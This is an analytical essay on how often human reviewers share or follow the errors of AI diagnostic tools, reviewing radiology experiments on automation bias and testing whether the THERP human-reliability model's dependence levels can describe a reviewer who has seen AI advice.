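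On the images that both dermatologists misjudged, the two models were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and also both right more often. On the images that both dermatologists got right, the models' errors were close to independent. Toups and colleagues find the extra joint successes puzzling. But if they calculated the expected rates from the models' accuracy on the misjudged images alone, any excess of cases that both models get wrong must come with an equal excess that both get right.

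This result compares the models with each other, so it doesn't show that they fail where dermatologists fail. Two models could fail together more often than expected on the images dermatologists misjudge, yet make fewer errors on those images than on others. The result does suggest that these images are a mixture, some easy for both models and some hard for both. Toups and colleagues do find a link between human and machine difficulty in a dataset of facial expressions. The more human annotators disagreed about an expression, the more often three commercial systems all got it wrong. The systems also failed together on some faces that every annotator labelled the same way.

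*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, by Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), suggests one reason why the overlap between human and machine errors could vary even within a single task. They blurred mammograms by varying amounts and showed them to ten radiologists and five neural networks. Blurring made both groups worse at identifying cancer from microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits. For soft-tissue lesions such as masses, it made the networks worse but had no effect on the radiologists, who evidently didn't use the fine detail that blurring removes. Makino and colleagues did not measure how far the errors overlapped, but slight blurring could plausibly lead radiologists and AI to err on the same microcalcification cases, and lead the AI to make errors on masses that radiologists would catch.

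### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily cause fewer joint failures. Suppose a new version of the AI in the example makes 50 errors on the 1,000 scans instead of 100. If the developers fixed half of the errors that the radiologist shares and half of those she doesn't, she would still miss 30% of the AI's errors, and joint failures would fall from 30 to 15. If they fixed only errors on scans that she reads correctly, there would still be 30 joint failures, and she would miss 60% of the AI's errors. The overlap would be greater even though the pair had not become worse.

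The evidence doesn't show a consistent relationship between an image classifier's accuracy and how consistently it errs on the same cases as people. Geirhos and colleagues compared each network's general accuracy with its human-machine kappa on four kinds of picture. They found no relationship for the shape-and-texture pictures or line drawings, a positive one for silhouettes, and a negative one for ordinary photographs, for which they had only two human observers. The positive relationship for silhouettes may arise partly because accuracy on the pictures limits how high kappa can be. The networks were right on 24% to 56% of silhouettes and people on 75%, so the maximum possible kappa rose from about 0.2 for the least accurate network to about 0.6 for the most accurate.

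The thirteen classifiers tested by Liu and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. The annotator was also wrong on 26% to 31% of the pictures that each classifier got wrong, and this share showed no clear trend with the classifier's accuracy. The number of pictures that both got wrong therefore fell roughly in proportion to the classifier's errors. But the classifiers differed in accuracy by less than six percentage points, and all had learned from the same kind of data.

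Li and colleagues argue that recent vision models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, since their kappas are similar to those an earlier benchmark found for older models. This comparison is loose. As Klein and colleagues describe it, the earlier benchmark calculated kappa separately for each type and strength of distortion and then averaged the results, which removes the overlap caused by mixing easy and hard pictures. Because the two methods differ, they could give similar kappas even if the models' similarity to people had risen or fallen. All of these results concern image classifiers released by 2024, so they don't show how the far more capable systems of 2026 compare.

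Among AI models, there is better evidence that overlap grows. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When they had models grade other models' answers, all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a more accurate model from another family 67%.

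Toups and colleagues found a related pattern in commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, cases that all its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but, on average, only 10% of those it did fix. In one year, Amazon's system for classifying the sentiment of reviews fixed 78 errors that both its competitors also made, but introduced 78 new errors that both also made.

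These findings are a reason to doubt that one AI can independently check another. They don't show that people's errors are becoming more like the models'. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested made very similar errors, which had little in common with people's errors. Models could become even more alike by converging on mistakes that few people would make.

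## How often do expert readers follow wrong suggestions?

To measure influence rather than shared difficulty, researchers have to show reviewers wrong advice and record how they respond. Most such experiments with experts come from radiology.

An experiment that isolates influence needs a known right answer for every case, for instance from a biopsy or several years of follow-up. It also needs readings of the same cases with the wrong advice and without any. If nothing else differs between the readings, the change in the error rate comes from the advice:

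influence = P(reviewer wrong | wrong advice shown) − P(reviewer wrong | no advice)

Many studies have no unaided reading, so they compare wrong advice with correct advice. This gives a larger difference than comparing wrong advice with no advice, because correct advice improves people's performance. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students' miss rate was almost 70 percentage points higher with wrong advice than with correct advice. Compared with no advice, wrong advice raised the miss rate by only 29 points, and correct advice lowered it by 41.

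Counting how often people agree with wrong advice has a similar flaw, because some of them would have given the same wrong answer alone.

### Wrong suggestions compared with correct ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

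| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Most that can have followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The last column is a maximum because a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong category. When the suggestion was right, every correct rating agreed with it, so the inexperienced radiologists agreed with right suggestions about 80% of the time. They may have agreed with wrong ones just as often. The very experienced radiologists could evidently tell the two apart to some extent, since they agreed with 82% of right suggestions and at most 55% of wrong ones.

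These figures don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because there was no comparison with unaided reading. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. If they would have rated 70% correctly, the drop was 50 points. Each radiologist also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so part of the gap in accuracy could reflect a difference in how hard the mammograms were to read.

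Explanations and warnings seem to do little to stop expert readers from following wrong suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms with a suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six of them by only one category. Some radiologists could also open a heatmap of the areas that supposedly led to the suggestion, and some could see a list of the image features behind it. In a second study, radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both. Radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions in all these conditions, and the explanations and videos had only limited effects. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so wrong suggestions came with a plausible-looking justification. *Augmentation or erosion?*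 describes a similar result, in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their AI-literacy training.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave some people right advice and others wrong advice on the same cases, so that the cases with right and wrong advice were equally difficult. They used ChatGPT to write 15 breast-imaging reports about invented patients, each with an estimated risk of cancer. Each report had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that differed by at least 33 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents each saw one version of every report, chose a BI-RADS category and decided what to do next, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

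| Residents | Decision | Correct with sensible estimate | Correct with wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced | Management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that even residents who identify a lesion correctly may let a wrong estimate change how they manage it. Across all residents, management accuracy fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. Category accuracy fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Among early-stage residents, category accuracy also fell by 19 points, so they did not simply keep the right category and change the management. The researchers scored the two decisions separately, so the totals don't show how often a resident chose the right category but the wrong management.

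The most worrying result was how early-stage residents managed malignant cases. They made the right decision in 92% of these cases when the estimate was sensible and in 48% when it was wrong. They seem to have had some doubts, since their median confidence on a five-point scale was 4 for sensible estimates and 3 for wrong ones. The advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1.

### The same cases with and without AI

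In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. On half the scans, the software had mistakenly marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The researchers had not planted these mistakes.

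For each stretch of artery, the radiologists rated whether an aneurysm was present, from 1 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly). The table shows how they judged the places that the software had marked wrongly. Each group had three radiologists, who made 30 such judgments with the AI and 30 without.

| Radiologists | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with AI | Recommended MRI follow-up without AI | Recommended MRI follow-up with AI |
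|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

Without the AI, all three groups were unsure or thought they saw an aneurysm at more than a third of these places. This suggests shared difficulty, in which features that fool the software also tend to look suspicious to people. The marks had a large influence on the inexperienced radiologists, a smaller and not statistically significant influence on the middle group, and no net influence on the most experienced.

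The software also helped the radiologists find aneurysms. Across all nine, the share of aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97%, while specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the radiologists cleared, stayed at 79%. The inexperienced radiologists found every aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% without it, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. An evaluation that counted only aneurysms found would show the largest benefit for the inexperienced radiologists, even though the software misled them most.

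Kim and colleagues measured influence only for false alarms. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, also measured it for cancers that an AI had missed. Ten readers from the English breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The researchers knew from pathology or three years of follow-up which women had cancer, and they deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed.

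The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers (about 10) unaided in the first round and 39% (5 or 6) with the AI in the second. The median reader's error rate on the AI's misses therefore rose from 29% to 61%, almost exactly as in the invented example of 1,000 scans.

All ten readers appear to have found fewer of these cancers with the AI than without it, so the drop was probably not due to a few careless people. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the p-value for the drop as 0.002. Taib and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each reader's two scores. With ten readers, 0.002 is the smallest p-value an exact version of the test can give, and it requires all ten to have changed in the same direction.

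The results for false alarms were different. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the software had marked, seeing the marks made readers less likely to recall the women, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Unaided, the readers had wanted to recall most of these women, so the software's false alarms again fell on images that people also found suspicious.

One possible reason is that each mark came with a score. In an example that AuntMinnie reproduces, the software marked three places on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. A reader may take a score of 35 as evidence that a place she was worried about is probably harmless.

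Part of the fall from 71% to 39% may have had nothing to do with the AI, because all the unaided readings came first. If the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, they would have recalled fewer healthy women and also missed more cancers. The 26 cancers that the software found could help settle this, since a general reluctance to recall should lower sensitivity on those too. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by having each radiologist read half the scans with the AI in the first session and the other half with it in the second.

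Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images, saw the AI's feedback on their answer and could then change it. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. The effect might be smaller because participants had already committed to an answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which mammogram readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

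Wrong advice doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested members of the public on questions where a language model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. Some participants answered alone, and others saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. When the model was right, seeing its answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, participants who saw its answers were 5.3 points more accurate than those who answered alone, but the difference was not significant.

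Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between these gains as over-reliance. They describe participants who used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions, or who stuck with the model's first answer when its second was correct. On average the wrong advice did no measurable harm, though some participants may well have relied on it in these ways. Participants got only 28.4% of these questions right unaided, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They also saw two answers, and the second may sometimes have been correct when the first was wrong. Shi and colleagues, however, found that committees that saw a model's answers were less accurate on questions the model got wrong, so the effect may depend on the questions and on how the advice is presented.

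### Three ways to miss a target

Alberdi and colleagues propose three main routes by which alerting software, in mammography or elsewhere, can lead to omission errors.

The first is that readers search less, either because they are short of time or because they have learned to expect little in unmarked areas. Eye-tracking offers some support. Taib and colleagues found that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated on it 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they read unaided. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved, and the study describes the search as more efficient. That holds when the software flags the area containing the cancer, but the same habit could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer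 elsewhere.

The readers' fixation rate fell by only about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second, while their misses roughly doubled. A reader can miss a cancer by skipping one place, so a small change in the average could hide an important one. Still, reduced search seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

A reader can also give the software's output more weight than its designers intended. In the mammography software that Alberdi and colleagues studied, a mark was only a reminder to look at a place, and the absence of a mark was not supposed to count as evidence. The procedure forbade radiologists who had already decided to recall a patient from cancelling the recall on the grounds that the software had marked nothing. Alberdi and colleagues call breaking this rule "explicit diagnostic misuse", because the radiologist or an observer could identify the decision that changed.

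This rule is harder to apply to newer software that gives a score, a risk estimate or a BI-RADS category. Such output is meant to affect the diagnosis, so a reader doesn't misuse it merely by changing her mind. She has to judge how much weight it deserves. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who reassessed mammograms with AI gave their reasons for any changes. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. So the AI sometimes made them surer of an answer without pointing out anything new in the image.

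The remaining route is for a radiologist to raise her threshold for acting on spots the software hasn't marked. She has a good reason to do this, because a screening programme can handle only a limited number of recalls and the software's marks create some extra ones. But she may raise it too far. This is harder to detect than explicit misuse, because she never made an earlier decision to recall to compare with her final one.

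A raised threshold would fit both of Taib and colleagues' results. Readers would recall fewer women whose cancers the software had not marked. They would also recall fewer healthy women, if some of the false recalls they made without the software were for places it had not marked.

Radiologists may also rely more on the software when they are very uncertain about a case and have no better evidence. Alberdi and colleagues saw evidence of this with cancers that were difficult to detect. If that holds generally, the AI influences readers most on the cases they find hard, and it tends to be wrong on many of those too. Shared difficulty and influence would then reinforce each other, so an experiment that attached wrong advice mostly to easy cases could underestimate how often readers follow an AI's real errors.

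The advice can also come from a person. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) gave radiologists a random number and told them it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram contained cancer. The radiologists gave their own estimate before they saw the mammogram and another afterwards.

Branch and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a reader gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the first study, 12 radiologists had an AUC of 0.46. In the second, 15 others had an AUC of 0.48 when they saw the random number and 0.71 when they did not. Seeing the random number seems to have removed most or all of the radiologists' ability to detect cancer.

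The first study included 72 judgments of mammograms with cancer and 72 of mammograms without, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.55, so the radiologists may have used a little of the evidence in the images. Asking them for an estimate before they saw the mammogram may have strengthened the anchor, because they had to commit to a figure with only the random number to go on. Many saw the mammogram for a second or less, though the researchers found no significant effect of viewing time. The experiment shows how strong anchoring can be under these conditions, but not how often a usually accurate AI would mislead a radiologist who has the full examination.

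### Does experience protect readers?

In several of these experiments, experienced readers were less likely to follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues scored radiologists' bias towards the AI when it suggested too high a category. The inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the middle group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2. In the aneurysm study, false marks had no net effect on the most experienced radiologists. Among the residents who read invented reports, advanced residents had about 90% lower odds of following a wrong estimate than early-stage residents.

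Experience alone does not stop readers from following wrong suggestions. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong category for more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The screening readers tested by Taib and colleagues had long experience, but they missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them. Branch and colleagues found no difference between mammography specialists and other radiologists, but each of their studies had only six specialists, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

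Experience may protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. A false mark directs the reader to a particular place, where an expert can recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel. If the software doesn't mark a cancer, the reader's expertise doesn't help if she never looks closely at it. The residents' results are compatible with this explanation. The residents read written descriptions of each finding, so they could not overlook one, and the advanced residents managed malignant cases correctly 96% of the time even when the AI's estimate was too low. But this explanation combines results from very different experiments. A direct test would compare novices and specialists on the same set of cancers that an AI had missed.

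If the explanation is right, assigning a more senior reviewer would do more to reduce unnecessary follow-up than to catch the AI's misses. Averaging experts' following rates across both kinds of AI error would also hide this difference, so researchers should report the rates for false alarms and misses separately.

### When readers reject correct advice

Readers can also rely on an AI too little. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even the inexperienced radiologists failed to follow about one in five correct suggestions. These errors reduce the benefit of correct advice, which is supposed to make up for the harm done by wrong advice.

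*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how readers treat an AI's opinion and a colleague's. In double reading, a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. In this study, the first reader was either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

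This result counts against the idea that people defer to machines more than to each other. However, the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so more of its wrong opinions were probably false alarms, which may be easier to overturn than missed cancers. Despite the readers' scepticism, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

Physicians may ignore good advice from a language model almost completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may not have known how to get useful answers from the model, or may have preferred their own conclusions when the two differed. The model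 had little net influence on them, whereas advice had much more influence in the mammography experiments, so how strongly people follow advice on one task is a poor guide to how strongly they follow it on another.

### Would the same thing happen in a clinic?

The suggestions in all these experiments were wrong unusually often, and real screening software with such high error rates would be of little use. In Taib and colleagues' set of 60 mammograms, the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy women. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

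A high AI error rate in an experiment doesn't by itself invalidate the results, because an analyst can multiply the reader's error rate on cases where the AI was wrong by a realistic AI error rate. But readers' behaviour may depend on how often the AI errs. Readers who notice frequent mistakes ought to become more suspicious, in which case the experiments would underestimate the AI's influence in a clinic where its mistakes are rare.

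Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. He puts the prevalence of disease in a North American screening population at about 0.4%, whereas two thirds of Taib and colleagues' mammograms showed cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which accurate computer prompts reduced this problem but inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers. This also suggests that laboratory figures for missed cancers could be too low, although nobody can work out by how much from experiments with so many cancers.

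Some researchers also encouraged readers to trust the AI before testing that trust. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. Kim and colleagues showed readers five correct findings beforehand, partly to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Early trust is one of the more realistic features of these experiments, because a radiologist who has used good software for a year will have seen far more than ten correct suggestions. The instruction to look at the marks first is more specific to the aneurysm study, and the results might have been different if readers had examined the images first.

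Small samples are a bigger problem. Each experience group in the aneurysm study had three people, so one unusually cautious radiologist could have changed a group's result considerably. The most experienced group showed no net change, but that result is compatible with a modest effect in either direction. Taib and colleagues had only ten readers and 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' results were consistent, so their sensitivity probably did fall on those cancers, but 14 cancers cannot represent all the kinds that software misses. Another 14 might have been harder or easier to find unaided, and readers might have relied on the AI more or less.

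Readers may also be less careful in experiments, where no patients are at risk, or more careful because they know researchers are watching. The best evidence from practice is a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without.

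A cancer missed by both the AI and the radiologists would often appear later as an interval cancer. If radiologists had followed the AI's misses often enough to outweigh its benefits, the interval-cancer rate should have been clearly higher in the AI group. It was not, though the uncertainty allows an increase of up to 18%. This does not contradict the laboratory results because, as in the example of 1,000 scans, the radiologists could have been a weaker check on the AI's misses while finding more cancers overall. The trial's totals cannot isolate the influence of wrong advice, because the trial compared two complete ways of organising screening and the radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do.

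Clinics also create pressures that experiments leave out. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the software. An experienced reader who correctly dismisses a false mark in an experiment might still order a follow-up scan in practice.

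## Can THERP's dependence levels describe a reviewer who has seen the advice?

Swain and Guttmann wrote THERP for people working in a plant, but its arithmetic does not require the first failure to be human. Whaley and Kelly define dependence as any event that changes the probability of a later human failure, and that event can be a hardware failure. An analyst could therefore treat the AI's wrong output as the first failure and the reviewer's wrong final decision as the second.

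There is a reasonable case for using THERP's levels here. If wrong advice raises the reviewer's error rate above *k*, some value of *a* will reproduce the new rate exactly, whatever the psychology behind it. Even a badly chosen level is usually more accurate than assuming independence. Suppose a reviewer has a *k* of 1% and the true *a* is 0.22, so she misses 23% of the AI's errors. Assuming moderate dependence gives a prediction of 15%, while assuming independence gives 1%.

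Some value of *a* will fit any single measurement, so that fit is not evidence for the model. The test is whether the same value also fits a second measurement.

### What the reader studies imply

Let *c* be the reviewer's error rate when she sees wrong advice. Solving THERP's equation for *a* gives

a = (c − k) / (1 − k) = 1 − (1 − c) / (1 − k)

In the second form, *a* is the net share of her correct decisions that wrong advice turns into errors. If she would get 70 of 100 cases right alone but only 35 with wrong advice, *a* is 0.5. It measures influence alone only if *k* is her unaided error rate on the same cases. If the analyst uses her average error rate over all cases, *a* also includes shared difficulty.

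None of the studies in the next table published a degree of dependence. The values of *a* come from applying this formula to the studies' published error rates, and they are rough because the samples are small.

| Reviewers and wrong advice | Comparison error rate, *k* | Error rate with wrong advice, *c* | Fitted *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm scans, false marks: inexperienced | 36.7% | 76.7% | 0.63 |
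| Aneurysm scans: moderately experienced | 40.0% | 53.3% | 0.22 |
| Aneurysm scans: very experienced | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0 |
| Mammograms, wrong category: inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 0.75 |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 0.70 |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 0.45 |
| Prescribing, missing alert: students | 49.1% | 77.8% | 0.56 |
| Screening, unmarked cancers: specialists | 29% | 61% | 0.45 |
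| Screening, false marks: specialists | 79% | 61% | −0.86 |

The aneurysm figures come from Kim and colleagues, the mammogram categories from Dratsch and colleagues, the prescribing figures from Lyell and colleagues, and the screening figures, which are medians, from Taib and colleagues. All seven positive values are above THERP's moderate level of 0.143, and most are near or above its high level of 0.5. The low level of 0.05 would have been far too small wherever wrong advice made reviewers worse.

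The mammogram values of *a* are probably too high because the comparison rate, *k*, comes from mammograms with correct advice, which lowers it. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly without advice, their *a* would be 0.60 instead of 0.75.

The aneurysm values have a proper unaided baseline but are imprecise. If we treat each group's 30 judgments in each condition as independent, the rough 95% interval for *a* is 0.26 to 0.82 for the inexperienced group, −0.26 to 0.52 for the middle group, and −0.47 to 0.32 for the most experienced group. The middle group's results are therefore compatible with zero, low, moderate or high dependence.

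The answer also depends on what counts as an error. In the table, any rating other than "certainly not an aneurysm" counts as an error. If only a recommendation for a follow-up scan counts, the same judgments give about 0.57, 0.09 and −0.09. The order of the groups stays the same, but the middle group moves from above moderate dependence to below it.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Each THERP dependence level also has an equation for success after success, which gives the analyst a second measurement to check. When the AI is right, that equation puts the reviewer's error rate at (1 − a)k. Under THERP, then, the same *a* that raises her error rate when the AI is wrong must lower it when the AI is right.

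In the example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist's unaided error rate was 10%. With advice, she was wrong on 60% of the scans the AI got wrong, which requires an *a* of 0.56, and on 2% of the scans it got right, which requires an *a* of 0.80. If the analyst uses 0.56 for both, the equation predicts 40 errors on the 900 scans the AI got right, instead of the actual 18. If the analyst uses 0.80 for both, it predicts that the radiologist will miss 82% of the AI's errors, instead of the actual 60%.

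Shared difficulty accounts for only part of the mismatch. The radiologist found the AI-wrong scans harder to begin with, but the two values of *a* still differ, at 0.43 and 0.74, when we use her own unaided rate for each set of scans (30% and just under 8%).

The prescribing experiment gives a similar result, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to the invented numbers. Because assignment was random, the students' unaided miss rate is a fair baseline for both kinds of advice. Their miss rate with wrong advice gives an *a* of 0.56, and their miss rate of 8.3% with correct advice gives 0.83.

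An older nuclear study shows where the restriction comes from. Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, modelled control-room operators who receive advice from a fault-diagnosis system. They took error rates from the THERP handbook for tasks such as reading an indicator, but used two separate probabilities instead of its dependence levels. The first, *q*, is the probability that an operator who is right keeps her answer when the system is wrong. The second, *r*, is the probability that an operator who is wrong changes her answer when the system is right. In their model, the assessment is wrong if the operator and the system are both wrong.

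THERP's single weight sets *q* to 1 − *a* and *r* to *a*, so the two always add up to 1. A reviewer who fits this model copies good and bad advice equally often, so anything that makes her better at accepting corrections makes her worse at resisting mistakes. For the prescribing students, the net rates correspond to a *q* of about 0.44 and an *r* of about 0.83, which add up to 1.27. They followed wrong advice far too often, but they accepted right advice more often than someone who blindly copied all advice at that rate would have.

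This is a serious omission, because a reviewer's main job is to tell good advice from bad. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, avoids it by counting the two effects separately. It counts the cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation but unassisted reviewers were right, and the cases where assisted reviewers agreed with a correct recommendation but unassisted reviewers were wrong. The assisted reviewers accepted most of the correct recommendations and also caught most of the AI's mistakes.

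An analyst could keep using THERP's equations by choosing one dependence level for failures and another for successes. This would fit better, but it would depart from THERP's scheme, which assigns one level to each pair of tasks.

### What happens to the overall error rate

Let *p* be the AI's error rate. Combining THERP's equations for right and wrong advice gives the reviewer's error rate over all cases:

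p[a + (1 − a)k] + (1 − p)(1 − a)k = ap + (1 − a)k

This is a weighted average of the AI's error rate and the reviewer's own. It equals *k* only if *a* is zero or the two rates are the same, so the reviewer's overall error rate generally moves towards the AI's as dependence rises.

THERP's equations average the AI's error rate with the reviewer's unassisted error rate, so they cannot predict that the pair will do better than either alone, which is what people who deploy AI advice usually hope for. In the example of 1,000 scans, the AI and the radiologist are each wrong on 10%, so every level predicts that she will be wrong on 10% with advice, but she is wrong on 7.8%. Campagner and colleagues' endoscopists were right about 77% of the time alone and 80% with an AI that was right 73% of the time, whereas any single *a* would predict between 73% and 77% with the AI. In the legal study, unassisted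 reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement, but assisted reviewers outperformed it on most of them.

Because of the average, a higher dependence level also may not be the cautious choice. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of cases and the reviewer on 20%.

| Level | Joint failures | All reviewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 20% |
| High | 3% | 12.5% |
| Complete | 5% | 5% |

Moving from zero to complete dependence multiplies joint failures by five but cuts total errors by three quarters. An analyst who picked a high level to be pessimistic would make the system look much safer overall, because under the success equation the reviewer makes fewer errors of her own as she copies more of the AI's correct answers.

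### Impossible and missing values

Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, show that THERP's levels can also conflict with the error rates an analyst starts from. Their example has a first event with a probability of 0.7 and a second with a probability of 0.04. Even if the second event only ever happens together with the first, its probability given the first cannot exceed 0.04/0.7, or 0.057. THERP's equation gives 0.088 at low dependence and 1 at complete dependence. (Herberger and Boring quote a THERP range of 0.028 to 0.7, but those are probabilities of both events happening. The conflict is there either way.)

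The same thing can happen with an AI. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and a specialist is wrong on 1%. If she reads the cases without seeing the advice, she can miss at most 10% of the AI's errors, because missing that many would already account for all of her own errors. Moderate dependence implies that she misses 15%, and high dependence 50.5%, both of which are impossible.

If she sees the advice, both figures are possible, because the advice can cause errors she would not have made alone. But the analyst may not have noticed that, under THERP's equations, high dependence would raise this specialist's overall error rate from 1% to 5.5%. The analyst ought to ask whether anyone would deploy software that had this effect.

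Herberger and Boring prove that THERP agrees with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, only if the two events are equally likely. In their proof, they apply THERP's equation in both directions with the same weight, a. If the events have probabilities p and k, the joint probability is p[a + (1 − a)k] in one direction and k[a + (1 − a)p] in the other, a difference of a(p − k).

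A defender of THERP could reply that the equation applies only from an earlier task to a later one, and that *k* is a basic HEP, not an overall error rate. I find this convincing for influence, which goes only from the advice to the reviewer. It doesn't work for shared difficulty, where neither party's error comes first and the analyst has measured both error rates over all cases.

Herberger and Boring propose replacement levels that divide up the range of dependence probability theory allows. High dependence lies halfway between independence and the greatest possible overlap, and two lower levels lie a quarter and an eighth of the way. A matching set covers negative dependence. These levels would suit a specialist who reads without advice, but they fail for one who sees it, because the greatest possible overlap is calculated from her unaided error rate, and seeing the advice changes that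 rate.

Negative dependence can occur in practice. Taib and colleagues' readers had a false-recall rate of 79% without the software's false marks and 61% with them. THERP's lowest level is zero dependence, which would leave the rate at 79%. Even if the order of the readings explains part of the fall, no THERP level could represent a real improvement.

Leaving out negative dependence raises the estimate of joint failure, which a safety analyst might accept. It is a bigger problem when someone estimates *a* from data and sets negative values to zero, as Yang and Park do. If advice had no effect on several reviewers, chance would still put some of their estimates above zero and some below. Setting the negative estimates to zero would then make the average positive, which would wrongly indicate dependence.

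### One level for many kinds of case

Pooling all nine radiologists in the aneurysm study would give an *a* of about 0.29, which lies between moderate and high dependence and describes none of the three groups. The same problem occurs within one set of people, the screening specialists, whose *a* is 0.45 for cancers the software missed and −0.86 for harmless places it marked.

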